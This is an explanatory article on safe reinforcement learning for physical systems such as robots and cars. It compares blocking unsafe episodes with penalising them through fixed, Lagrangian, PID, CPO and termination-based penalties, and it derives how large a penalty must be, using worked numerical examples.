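# Safety limits in reinforcement learning for physical systems: blocking unsafe episodes versus penalising them

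## What does it mean to keep a learning controller within limits?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error to control something. The program acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. Researchers have applied it to games, robots and the cooling of data centres. On a physical machine, the trials can do harm. For example, a program that is still learning to drive a car will sometimes drive badly.

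Safe reinforcement learning is the subfield that addresses this problem. One approach is to predict what a proposed controller will do and block it if the predicted danger is too high. Another is to let the controller run and lower its score when it exceeds a limit. Comparing the two requires defining some terms first, especially "safe", which researchers use for at least three different requirements.

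### Learning by trial and error

At each time step, the learner observes the *state*, a list of numbers describing the system at that moment, such as positions, speeds and temperatures. It then chooses an *action* using a rule called the *policy*. A policy usually has adjustable parameters, and learning consists of changing them. After each action, the system moves to a new state and the learner receives a *reward*, a number that a designer defines to measure how well the task is going. In the standard formulation, set out in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

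One run of the system, from a starting state to a fixed end time or a stop, is an *episode*, and the reward collected from start to end is the *return*. Many methods give later rewards less weight, multiplying by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

return = r(1) + γ·r(2) + γ²·r(3) + …

One can read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at any given step. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. A crash far enough in the future therefore barely changes the return.

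*Training* is the phase in which the policy changes, and *deployment* is the use of the finished policy. A finished policy may be faultless even if many of the policies tried during training were dangerous. The standard objective of maximising expected return does not prevent this. As *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) points out, it takes no account of the safety of intermediate decisions or the risks of exploration.

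Trial and error does little harm in a simulator. On a physical system, every trial takes time, usually several seconds, and adds wear, as Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017) explain in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*. In *SafePILCO*, Polymenakos, Rontsis and colleagues (2020) limit the joint angles of a simulated swimming robot because pushing real joints to the edge of their range can cause accumulated damage to joints, motors or links. Without those limits, their software learned to make the robot swim using 625 data points, drawn from about 3,000 steps of interaction. In a benchmark study they cite for comparison, 200,000 data points counted as the low-data case.

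In the same robot, behaviour that earns a high reward can also cause damage. When Polymenakos and colleagues left the joints unrestricted in their 2017 simulations, many runs produced a gait in which the robot bent its first joint with full force. This earned a high reward early in the episode, but the robot then stuck in the bent position, often with one or both motors still pushing.

### Two cars at a junction

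One task in the same paper is simple enough to follow by hand. Two cars approach a junction, and the learner controls one of them by accelerating or braking. The four state variables are the controlled car's position (x1) and velocity (x2) and the other car's position (x3) and velocity (x4). The centre of the junction is position 0 on both roads. The controlled car weighs 1,000 kg and the force on it is at most 2,000 newtons in either direction, so its speed can change by at most 2 metres per second each second. Both cars start 50 to 70 m away at about 10 m/s, and the other car holds its speed. The learner chooses a new force every half second for 25 seconds, so each episode has 50 steps.

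The reward depends only on the position of the controlled car and peaks beyond the junction. Nothing in it concerns the other car, so the limit has to come from somewhere else. It comes from the *safe set* S, the region of states in which the system must stay:

S = all states in which |x1| > a OR |x3| > a

Here a is a distance such as 10 m. The OR means that either car may be in the junction, provided that the other is more than 10 m from the centre. On a chart with the two positions as axes, the forbidden states form a square 20 m wide around the origin. A *violation* is an actual departure from S, in this case an entry into the square.

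### States that are already lost

Whether the car can stay in S depends on its velocity, even though the definition of S does not include velocity. Suppose that both cars are 20 m short of the centre and travelling at 10 m/s. The state is in S with 10 m to spare. The other car will occupy the junction zone between 1 and 3 seconds from now. Even under full braking, the controlled car enters the zone after 1.1 seconds, and even under full acceleration, it does not leave until 2.4 seconds. Both cars will therefore be inside the zone at 1.5 seconds, and no policy can prevent the crash.

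At 10 m/s the car needs 25 m to stop, so it must start braking at least 35 m from the centre to stop short of the zone. If it starts 50 m from the centre and keeps its speed, it reaches that point after 1.5 seconds, or three control steps.

The general concept here is the *viability kernel*. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, define it as the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure for all time:

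viability kernel = all states s for which at least one policy, started in s, never reaches a failure state

It is the largest set of states in which a controller can keep the system safe. Once the system leaves it, failure follows within a finite time. Massiani and colleagues conclude that telling a controller to avoid the failure states at every step is not enough, because the system may reach a state where no action can prevent failure. When the failure is a collision, roboticists call such states *inevitable collision states*, the term used in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022).

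These states are much more common at higher speeds. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) sampled 12,000 states of a simulated racing car near an obstacle and tried 22 emergency manoeuvres from each. In 2.6% of the states clear of the obstacle, none of the manoeuvres avoided a collision. The share was 0.34% below 1 m/s and 4.37% above 4 m/s. Adding manoeuvres beyond the eighteenth did not reduce the share of such states, so a shortage of manoeuvres does not explain it. The exact percentages are specific to one small car and one way of sampling, but the rise with speed should carry over to other vehicles.

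*ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests driving models by inserting objects into a car's path. At a look-ahead time of half a second, braking at up to 8 m/s² could not prevent the collision in 22% of the samples in one of its two data sets and 28% in the other. At longer look-ahead times, braking within that limit could prevent the collision in every sample.

A limit therefore has to take effect at the edge of the viability kernel, which the system may cross well before it reaches the edge of S. While the learner is still discovering the machine's dynamics, nobody knows exactly where the kernel's edge lies, so methods have to estimate it, usually by predicting some distance ahead.

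### Three requirements that all pass as "safe"

Let s(t) be the state at step t of an episode with T steps, and let the cost c(t) be 1 if s(t) lies outside S and 0 otherwise.

**A budget for expected cost.** This is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), one of the most popular formulations according to Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The learner maximises expected return subject to

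E[c(1) + c(2) + … + c(T)] ≤ κ

where E is the average over many episodes and κ is the budget. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this plain sum; other versions discount later costs as they discount later rewards. The cost need not be a count of violations, and the formulation fits best where it measures a resource. The example in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is an electric car whose energy use must stay within its battery charge until it reaches a charging station. Spending most of that budget is harmless. It is less clear what a budget of five collisions would mean.

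**A limit on the risk per episode.** The probability that an entire episode stays in the safe set must be high enough:

Pr[s(1) ∈ S, s(2) ∈ S, …, s(T) ∈ S] ≥ 1 − ε

The *risk limit* ε is the highest accepted probability that an episode contains a violation. Polymenakos and colleagues write Q for the probability on the left, and they require it to exceed 0.9 at the junction. Their paper uses ε both for this threshold and for the equivalent tolerated risk of 0.10. Here ε means the risk, so its value is 0.10.

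**No violation, ever.** The probability must be exactly 1:

Pr[s(t) ∈ S for every t] = 1

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adopts this version because a CMDP can permit rare but catastrophic failures, and describes it as the limiting case of a CMDP with a budget of zero. A controller can meet this standard only if the system starts inside the viability kernel and disturbances cannot push it out. Polymenakos and colleagues use a system model with Gaussian noise, so a disturbance of any size has some probability, however small. A method built on such a model can limit the risk of failure but cannot rule it out.

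The differences are large in practice. Take three policies and run each for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, treating the observed frequencies as the true ones:

| Policy | Violating steps | Expected cost per episode | Episode risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 in one episode, none in the other 99 | 5 | 1% |
| B | 5 in every episode | 5 | 100% |
| C | 1 in each of 50 episodes, none in the rest | 0.5 | 50% |

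With a budget of 5, policies A and B both pass and look identical. With a risk limit of 5%, A passes and B fails. If the designer tightens the budget to 1, C passes and A fails, even though A ranks above C under the risk limit. None of the three policies meets a requirement of no violations.

The better measure depends on how the damage happens. If first contact wrecks the car, any further steps it spends in the junction don't matter, so the episode risk is the figure to limit. If each step in a forbidden position strains a joint a little more, the number of such steps is closer to the real harm.

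The probability of at least one violation in an episode is never greater than the expected number of violating steps, an inequality given in the survey by Wachi and colleagues. A designer can thus enforce a risk limit of ε by setting the budget κ equal to ε, but this can be much stricter than the risk limit requires. A budget of 0.01 allows an average of one violating step per 100 episodes, whereas policy A meets a 1% risk limit with 500. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise note that a constraint on a suitable cost function can imply the probability constraint, although the two formulations are not equivalent in general. The two formulations do coincide if every episode stops at its first violation, because no episode can then contain more than one violating step.

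The risk limit applies to each episode separately, but training takes many episodes. At the junction, Polymenakos and colleagues allow up to 15 per training run. If each of the 15 carried exactly the permitted 10% risk, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation during the run would be 79%. A 10% limit is therefore a weak guarantee for a whole training run unless the actual risks are well below it.

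Mestres and colleagues observe that the usual algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by contrast, deals with problems in which the constraint must hold with probability 1 even during training.

### Where a limit can act

A designer can apply a limit before an episode starts. At the junction, a *safety check* predicts the full 25 seconds under the proposed policy and estimates the probability that the system stays in S throughout. If the estimate is below 1 − ε, the episode does not run and is called a *blocked episode* rather than an *executed* one.

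A limit can also apply to individual actions. A *safety filter*, or shield, lets the policy choose each action and replaces it only when it looks unsafe, for example by braking when the car is about to pass the last point from which it can stop in time. Each replacement is called an *override*. Mestres and colleagues point out that filters can guarantee the safety of the running system but do not directly find the best policy under a constraint.

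Finally, designers can add the limit to the learning objective. A *penalty weight* sets how much a violation, or the predicted risk of one, counts against reward. The penalty makes the learning algorithm less likely to select an unsafe policy, but does not by itself stop one from running. Designers can also combine these mechanisms. Polymenakos and colleagues, for example, include the predicted probability of staying safe in the objective and check each policy before it runs.

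## How do penalties steer a controller away from its limits?

The simplest way to put a limit into the learning objective is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward at every violating step:

penalised reward = r(t) − w·c(t)

Here c(t) is 1 outside the safe set and 0 inside it, as before, and w is the penalty weight. Nothing else in the learning algorithm has to change. The weight sets how much reward the controller loses for each step outside the safe set. Suppose that crossing the junction ahead of the other car earns 12 more units of reward than waiting, but puts both cars in the forbidden square for one step. With a weight of 10, crossing still earns 2 units more than waiting despite the collision, so the weight must exceed 12 to make waiting the better choice.

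### A smooth penalty around each obstacle

A penalty that applies only at the boundary gives the learner no warning as it gets close. Deisenroth, Rasmussen and Fox (2011), in *Learning to Control a Low-Cost Manipulator using Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, instead used penalties that build up gradually. Their robot arm had to stack five blocks on a sixth without hitting the tower. The arm cost about $370 and had no joint sensors, and a tap on its base made the gripper swing in a radius of about 2 cm. A depth camera tracked the foam block in the gripper.

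The method builds on PILCO (probabilistic inference for learning control), an algorithm designed to learn from very few trials. After each trial, PILCO fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a function's value and how uncertain that prediction is. Here, it predicts how far the block will move after a given action. PILCO then uses the model to predict a probability distribution over the block's position at each step of a 5-second episode under the current policy. It adjusts the policy until the expected cost of the predicted episode stops falling, runs the new policy once on the robot, and adds the new data to the model.

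To keep the arm off the tower, Deisenroth and colleagues added a bell-shaped penalty for each block already in place:

cost(x) = −(closeness to the target) + Σ w(j)·exp(−d(j)² / 2σ²)

Here d(j) is the distance from the centre of block j, σ sets how far the penalty reaches, and w(j) is the weight, set to 1 throughout. PILCO averages this cost over the predicted distribution of positions. Early in training the model is uncertain and the distribution is wide, so part of it can overlap the tower even when the most likely path misses it. The cost then favours policies that keep a greater distance than they will need later.

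The arm hit the tower 75 times in 200 training episodes without the penalties, and 7 times in another 200 with them. The penalised controllers also placed the block successfully in 89% of test runs on average, against 42% for the others, which often clipped the top block. The penalties had two small drawbacks: controllers began to improve one or two rounds later, and the optimal position shifted from the target to a point slightly above the tower. Deisenroth and colleagues state that penalties of this kind discourage collisions but do not strictly exclude them.

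A weight of 1 happened to suit the foam blocks. Polymenakos and colleagues used the same penalties in a baseline for their own method, called PILCOPen, and tried several weights on the junction task. In 720 episodes, a weight of 1 led to 614 collisions, a weight of 10 to 32, and a weight of 20 to 81. The average task cost roughly doubled between weights 1 and 10, from 5.06 to 9.87. Oddly, the heaviest penalty did worse than the middle one. Some of the difference may be luck, since this kind of policy search can get stuck in poor solutions and a different batch of 240 episodes at weight 10 had no collisions.

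The swimming robot showed the same trade-off between violations and return more clearly. With a penalty weight of 1, it violated its joint limits in an average of 7.4 out of 10 episodes, and its best return averaged 10.63. With a weight of 10, the averages fell to 0.3 out of 10 episodes and a best return of 4.80.

The range of useful penalty weights can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but required it to stay in a zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot ran the circle and incurred large penalties for leaving the zone. With a weight of 5, it avoided the penalties but never learned to earn any reward.

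### Learning the weight

Part of the difficulty is that a penalty weight has no meaning of its own. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the best policy under a given budget stays the same, but the weight that produces it becomes ten times larger. The budget κ of a constrained Markov decision process is easier to choose, because it has a unit, such as violating steps per episode. The *Lagrangian method* lets the designer set the budget and makes the algorithm find the weight. The learner maximises

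J − λ·(J_C − κ)

where J is the expected return, J_C is the expected cost, and λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, takes over the role of w. In each round, the learner runs a batch of episodes and measures their average cost. The algorithm then corrects the weight and updates the policy:

λ ← max(0, λ + α·(measured cost − κ))

The weight λ rises when the cost is above the budget and falls when it is below, at a rate set by the learning rate α. The maximum keeps λ from going negative, because a negative weight would reward violations.

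Take α = 0.05, a budget of 5 violating steps per episode and a starting weight of 0. Suppose that the average cost in the first three rounds is 25, 15 and 5:

| Round | Measured cost | Excess over budget | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

By round 3 the policy meets the budget and the weight stops changing. The system had to exceed the budget to get there, because only steps outside the safe set beyond the budget raise the weight. With 20 episodes per round, it has spent 900 steps outside the safe set, 600 more than the budget allowed. As Achiam and colleagues point out, only the policy at convergence is sure to be within budget.

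After round 3, the policy may keep adapting to the weight of 1.5 and become more cautious than necessary. If the cost then falls to 0, the weight drops by 0.05 × 5, to 1.25. Cost cannot be negative, so 0.25 is the most the weight can fall in one round with these settings, although it rose by 1.0 in the first. A weight that has grown too large therefore takes many rounds to come down, and the learner gives up reward in the meantime. Once the weight is too low, the cost rises over the budget again.

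Achiam and colleagues saw a different failure with the circling robot. For about 350 rounds it stayed roughly within its limit, mainly because it could not yet run. When it learned to run, the cost spiked because the penalty weight needed to restrain it rose faster than the update could increase the actual weight. On simpler tasks, they also tried starting with a very high weight of 1,000. This kept the cost within the limit but could substantially reduce the return.

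Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the existing convergence proofs rely on the penalty weight changing more slowly than the policy. This limits how fast the weight can adapt while those proofs still apply, so many policies that break the constraint may run before the penalty takes full effect.

### A weight that reacts sooner

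Stooke and colleagues diagnosed the oscillation by treating the weight λ as the output of a feedback controller, like a thermostat that adjusts a heater. As long as λ stays above zero, it equals α times the sum of all past excesses. Engineers call this *integral control*, and it is known to overshoot. The sum grows while the cost is above the budget, so the penalty is strongest when the cost comes back down to the budget, and the cost keeps falling.

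Their remedy is the *PID* controller, a standard industrial design that adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

- Δ is the current excess, the measured cost minus the budget.
- I is the running sum of excesses, never allowed below zero.
- ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell.

The proportional term repairs the slow response. Take the costs from the table again, with K_I = K_P = 0.05 and no derivative term. The weights become 2.0, 2.0 and 1.5 instead of 1.0, 1.5 and 1.5. The first response is twice as strong, and the extra pressure is gone by the time the cost reaches the budget. (In a real run, the stronger penalty would also change the later costs.)

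The derivative term can raise the penalty weight before the cost exceeds its budget. Suppose the cost rises from 1 to 4 with a budget of 5. The integral term still shrinks because the cost is below budget, but a derivative term with K_D = 0.1 adds 0.3 to the weight because the cost rose by 3. The designer still has to keep the integral term, since only it can remove a small, persistent excess.

Stooke and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots are penalised for touching hazards as they move around an arena. The ordinary Lagrangian method produced oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the environments. Raising the learning rate removed the oscillation but eventually lowered the return. At the highest rates, the penalty weight swung between its extremes and interrupted task learning. Adding proportional control damped the oscillation at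 moderate rates and kept returns high, and derivative control removed the overshoot in the example they show.

A paper from another group, *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a competing method, reports no significant difference between the PID version and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. In its test with a simulated car, the average safety cost during training was 13.72 with PID and 16.65 without. The 99th percentile, which describes the worst episodes, was 83 with PID and 64 without.

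The two results are compatible if the benefit depends on the task. Stooke and colleagues showed their clearest gains on a 12-jointed walking robot, and they compared the methods across a wide range of learning rates. Much of the improvement was that a badly chosen rate did less harm, so the advantage will be smaller over a method that has already been tuned. Their method also adds two more settings to choose.

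### Limiting each step of learning

Achiam and colleagues took another route with *constrained policy optimisation* (CPO). Instead of carrying a weight from round to round, CPO works out a new one for every update. It also predicts the cost of the next policy before adopting it. Each update solves this problem:

maximise the predicted gain in return

subject to (current cost + predicted change in cost) ≤ κ

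and (average difference between the new and old policies) ≤ δ

The last condition defines a *trust region*, the set of policies close enough to the current one that the predictions should hold. CPO compares the probabilities that the two policies assign to each action, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

CPO predicts a new policy's return and cost using only episodes from the current policy. It reweights them by how much more or less often the new policy would take each action, but assumes that the new policy would visit the same states. This is accurate for very small policy changes. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the predictions match the true return and cost to first order at the current policy and become less accurate further away.

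Errors can still leave the policy above the cost limit. If no policy in the trust region appears to satisfy the constraint, CPO drops the reward from that update and only reduces the cost. It then checks every proposed update against the sampled data and shortens the step until the estimated constraint holds.

What CPO repairs, then, is the lag. A newly computed weight carries no backlog of old excesses, and the circling robot's sudden ability to run changes the weight at the next update. Achiam and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the new policy's cost can exceed the budget:

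J_C(new) ≤ κ + √(2δ)·γ·m / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, and m is the largest average change in future cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step. The bound can be too loose to guarantee that policies stay near the budget during training. For γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and m = 1, the second term is about 1,400. A policy that violated the limit at every step forever would have a discounted cost of only 100, so the bound rules out no policy. The bound would come within 5 of the budget only if m were below about 0.004. Achiam and colleagues derived an update that strictly keeps the cost within the budget, but they judged its steps too small for practical use and built CPO as an approximation.

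The case for CPO therefore rests on its performance in simulation, where it drove the cost almost directly to the limit and held it there, while the ordinary Lagrangian method over- and under-corrected. Adding a safety margin, by raising the cost in states where a learned model predicted a violation soon, almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors.

CPO did less well in later comparisons. Stooke and colleagues cite a Safety Gym benchmark in which simple Lagrangian algorithms performed as well as CPO or better. In the car test in *Saute RL*, CPO's average safety cost during training was 16.75, about the same as the Lagrangian method's 16.65 and not far below the unconstrained learner's 19.88. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) also object, in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that each CPO update involves inverting a large matrix, which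 takes a lot of computation for big neural networks, and that handling several constraints at once requires a further optimisation inside each update.

### Adding a quadratic term

*Augmented Lagrangian* methods keep the simple weight update and strengthen the objective instead. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, apply one to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm that restricts the size of each policy change by a cheaper method than CPO's. With φ = J_C − κ for the excess, the learner maximises

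J − λ·φ − (β/2)·max(0, φ)²

The quadratic term grows quickly with the excess and is zero within the budget. When the cost rises by one unit, the objective falls by λ + β·max(0, φ), which is in effect the penalty weight. With β = 0.05 and the three costs from the table, this weight is 2.0, 2.0 and 1.5 once λ has been updated in each round. Proportional control gives the same numbers because both methods add a multiple of the current excess. Stooke and colleagues note this similarity, but warn that a quadratic penalty also introduces a second term into the learning dynamics that may not be stabilising.

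The multiplier is still needed because the quadratic term has zero gradient at the edge of the budget. With that term alone, the policy would settle somewhat above the limit unless β were enormous. The multiplier keeps steady pressure on the policy at the limit, so a finite β is enough in theory. Zhang and colleagues avoid the multiplier by penalising the excess itself rather than its square, with a fixed weight that only has to be large enough. Inside the budget, their learner reduces to ordinary PPO.

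Ding and colleagues also offer a version with "momentum", which adds k·(current cost − previous cost) to each update of λ. These cost differences sum over the rounds to the current cost minus the initial cost. As long as λ stays above zero, the addition therefore behaves like Stooke's proportional term rather than the derivative one, although Ding and colleagues describe it as a derivative-type correction.

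The method was tested on several simulated robots, including a four-legged one with limits on joint position, joint velocity and motor torque. The budgets allowed violations in 1%, 0.1% and 0.005% of time steps respectively. Ordinary PPO exceeded the position limit in 8.3% of steps. Both versions of the new method met all three budgets, but so did PPO with the standard Lagrangian update, whose reward was less than 2% below the momentum version's (27.07 against 27.59).

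Those figures come from a single random seed (one set of random starting conditions). When Ding and colleagues repeated the training with five seeds, the basic version clearly met every budget on one seed and the momentum version on two. Each version also had one borderline seed. The original seed was among the successes for both.

The gap in reward was much larger on a simulated arm that had to reach random positions, where the basic version scored 35.38 and the standard Lagrangian method scored 18.66. But PPO with no constraints scored only 18.47. Removing a constraint cannot lower the best achievable reward, so the difference must come partly from how well each training run went, not just from how each method handles the limit.

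A larger β did not help. By the researchers' own criterion, the results on the four-legged robot met the budgets when β was up to 20 times its default value, but broke at least one of them at 50 and 100 times. The researchers suggest that an excessive quadratic penalty amplifies noise in the estimates and causes overcorrection. They also acknowledge that a constrained Markov decision process gives only soft constraints, and plan to add a shield.

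### Ending the episode as a hidden penalty

Many training set-ups penalise violations implicitly by ending the episode when the robot falls or hits something. The learner loses whatever reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode, and this loss acts as the penalty. Stopping the motors at that point may prevent further damage, but the violation has already happened.

When a violation ends the episode, the penalty is the future reward the controller loses. If every step earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the discounted rewards of an endless episode add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so a violation forfeits 100. In an episode with a fixed end, the loss shrinks as the end approaches. With 50 steps, a reward of 1 per step and no discounting, a crash at step 10 forfeits 40 and a crash at step 45 forfeits 5, though the damage to the car may be the same.

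When rewards are negative, ending the episode at a violation encourages the learner to violate the limit. Designers often subtract 1 at every step until the task is finished, to encourage speed. At a discount factor of 0.99, continuing forever is worth −100 and stopping is worth 0, so a learner that cannot finish the task does best by violating the limit as soon as it can. A controller that can finish the task may have the same incentive. At the junction, a car that got across in 20 steps would collect −18.2, whereas one that crashed after 5 steps would collect −4.9.

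The usual fix is to add a constant to every reward so that none is negative, but the constant then acts as a penalty weight. Adding 2 to a reward of −1 makes an endless future worth 100, and adding 11 makes it worth 1,000, so the designer has again chosen how heavily to penalise a violation. If reaching the goal also ends the episode, the constant rewards the car for taking longer to get there. A separate one-off penalty for the violation avoids this, but the designer must set its weight explicitly.

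### Constraints as Terminations

Ending the episode at any violation also fails when there are many limits. A robot that has not yet learned to walk breaks some limit almost continuously, so it never sees a reward to learn from. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, replaced the abrupt stop with a graded one. Their algorithm, Constraints as Terminations, gives each violation a probability δ of cutting off future reward, and the probability grows with the size of the violation:

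δ(t) = max over i of [ p(i) · min(1, excess(i, t) / worst(i)) ]

Here excess(i, t) is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i at step t, or zero if it stays within the limit. The scale worst(i) is a moving average of the largest recent excess, and p(i) is the highest probability that limit i can produce. At each step, only the limit with the highest resulting probability counts.

The algorithm does not actually draw a random number and stop. It multiplies the reward at the current step and all later ones by 1 − δ, which has the same effect on average:

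maximise E[ Σ r(t) · Π γ·(1 − δ(k)) ], with the product over all steps k up to t

The simulated robot keeps moving after a violation, so the controller can still learn how to recover. Rewards must again be non-negative, because multiplying a negative reward by 1 − δ would shrink the loss and encourage violations.

Suppose a joint has a torque limit of 3 newton-metres and the motor applies 3.5. If the worst recent excess is 2 newton-metres and p is 0.25, then δ = 0.25 × 0.5/2 = 0.0625, which reduces the current and future rewards by about 6%. After ten such steps in a row, later rewards count for about 52% of what they otherwise would. The penalty for a given violation also increases automatically as training reduces the worst excess. Once the worst excess has fallen to 0.5, the same violation gives δ = 0.25.

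Chane-Sane and colleagues divide the limits into two groups. *Hard constraints* have p = 1 and cover collisions of the robot's knees or body and the force of its feet striking the ground. *Soft constraints* cover torque, joint speed and acceleration, and walking style, and their p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. The low initial value lets the robot explore movements that break a limit, and the later increase pushes it back within the limits. "Hard" means only that the ceiling on δ is 1. If a foot exceeds its force limit by 10 newtons when the worst recent excess is 40, the probability δ is 0.25, and any penalty comes after the foot has already struck too hard.

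The grading was essential in simulation. On a light four-legged robot with more than 60 constraint terms, a version that stopped at any violation and one that treated all constraints as hard both earned no reward. With a mixture of hard and soft constraints, the robot learned to walk, earned an average reward of 682.9 and exceeded the torque limit in 0.5% of time steps. Chane-Sane and colleagues' own adaptation of Zhang and colleagues' penalty method earned 593.2 and exceeded the limit in 8% of time steps. They had to turn two of its constraints into rewards before it would converge, so the comparison is better evidence of how easy the methods are to use than of the best that either can do.

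The 0.5% is a share of time steps, not episodes, so torque exceeds its limit for an average of 0.05 seconds in a 10-second episode. If that time is spread evenly across episodes, every episode contains a violation, and the policy would fail any limit on the risk per episode.

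## How large must a penalty be?

In the experiments described so far, designers found a workable penalty weight by trying several. For one class of problems, Massiani and colleagues prove in *Safe Value Functions* that a finite threshold p* exists. With any penalty above p*, every policy that maximises the penalised return keeps the system safe and performs the original task as well as any safe policy can. In theory, raising the penalty further does no harm.

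The theorem applies to deterministic systems, in which the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. Safety means that a system that starts in the viability kernel never fails. Failure ends the episode, and the learner receives a one-off penalty p. The theorem also assumes that once failure is unavoidable, it happens within some fixed number of steps T, whatever the controller does.

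### The threshold formula

For a system that moves in discrete time steps, the threshold is

p* = [ R_out·(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_min ] / γ^T

- R_out is the highest reward per step outside the viability kernel. The fraction beside it adds up T + 1 such rewards with discounting, so the product is the most that a doomed system can earn before it fails.
- R_leave is the highest reward for an action that leads out of the kernel or keeps the system outside it, and R_stay is the lowest reward for an action that keeps it inside. The difference covers the step on which the system leaves.
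- V_min is the lowest value in the kernel, meaning the return of the best safe policy from the worst possible starting state.
- γ^T is the share of the penalty that still counts when failure is T steps away.

The formula comes from comparing the best case for leaving the kernel with the worst case for staying:

leaving: at most R_leave + γ·[R_out·(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) − p·γ^T]

staying: at least R_stay + γ·V_min

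Leaving the kernel is worse than staying whenever the penalty p exceeds the threshold p*. The same reasoning extends to whole policies. If a policy starts in the kernel and eventually fails, a second policy can copy it until just before it leaves the kernel and then switch to a safe policy. Both receive the same rewards up to the switch, and the second receives more afterwards, so the failing policy cannot be optimal. Safe policies never incur the penalty, so their scores equal their ordinary returns, and the highest-scoring policy is the best safe one.

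The argument works because a requirement of zero violations turns the task into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem inside the kernel, with the unsafe actions removed. (A related theorem covers safety filters, which remove those actions directly.)

### Why a short-sighted learner needs a larger penalty

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the lowest safe value is 0, and failure can take up to 50 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, a system that can no longer avoid failure can earn at most 40.1, and the step on which it leaves adds about 1.0. A penalty 50 steps away keeps 60.5% of its value, so the threshold for the penalty is 41.1/0.605, or about 68.

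At a discount factor of 0.9, the learner has less to gain by leaving the kernel, 11.1 in total. But a penalty 50 steps away keeps just 0.5% of its value, so the threshold rises to about 2,150. The required penalty grows exponentially with the time to failure, and grows faster the more heavily the learner discounts the future.

However, a discount factor closer to 1 can make early failure more attractive when safe behaviour earns negative rewards, because the learner counts more of those rewards. The table applies the formula to the same 50-step problem with two ranges of reward. In the second range, the worst safe state earns −1 at every step forever.

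| Discount factor | Threshold, rewards 0 to 1 | Threshold, rewards −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2,147 | 4,303 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 235 |
| 0.999 | 53 | 1,106 |

These penalties are sufficient, but a smaller one may be enough, because the formula combines worst cases that need not occur together. The formula is exact in one example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot driving along a shelf. The robot loses 1 unit of reward per second on the shelf, gains 1 per second while falling off it, and gets 0 once it reaches the far end. From the ledge, the far end is 5 seconds away and the floor is 1 second away. Without discounting, driving to the far end loses 5 units and falling gains 1, so the penalty for hitting the floor must exceed 6. If the learner discounts so steeply that a penalty one second away keeps 0.7% of its value, the threshold is about 59.

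Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a similar threshold by a separate route. In their version, the system stays in the failed state and pays a cost C at every step from then on, with

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards, and H is the longest time to failure. For the 50-step problem with rewards from 0 to 1, C must exceed 0.65 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 193 at 0.9. The discounted sums of these costs are 65 and 1,930. The thresholds of 68 and 2,147 are higher because Massiani and colleagues allow for extra reward on the steps where the system leaves the kernel and fails.

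### Lowering the threshold

The threshold grows exponentially with the time to failure, so the most effective change is to penalise an earlier sign of failure. If the designer can recognise a doomed state within 10 steps instead of 50, the threshold at a discount factor of 0.9 falls from 2,147 to 23. For a car, this could mean applying the penalty when it can no longer brake in time, rather than when it collides, provided that the designer knows when that point is reached.

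The penalty needed also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. When they gave a reward of 1 only for resting exactly at the target point, any penalty above zero was enough. When they gave the same reward for being anywhere near the target, at any speed, the penalty had to reach 111, because a satellite moving too fast to recover could collect reward on its way to failure. With a different reward, which subtracted 1 for high speed and a further amount for using the thruster, the penalty had to reach 136.

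Designers often add such rewards to speed up learning, but these can make a previously adequate penalty too small, as in the satellite example. Adding reward inside the kernel or subtracting it outside does not raise the threshold, but the designer needs to know roughly where the kernel ends.

### When some risk is acceptable

The theorem no longer holds if the designer accepts a small risk. Massiani and colleagues show this with a two-action system. The safe action earns nothing and keeps the system where it is, while the unsafe action earns a reward of 1 and leads to failure. The discount factor γ is 0.1, and the discounted risk may be at most 0.01.

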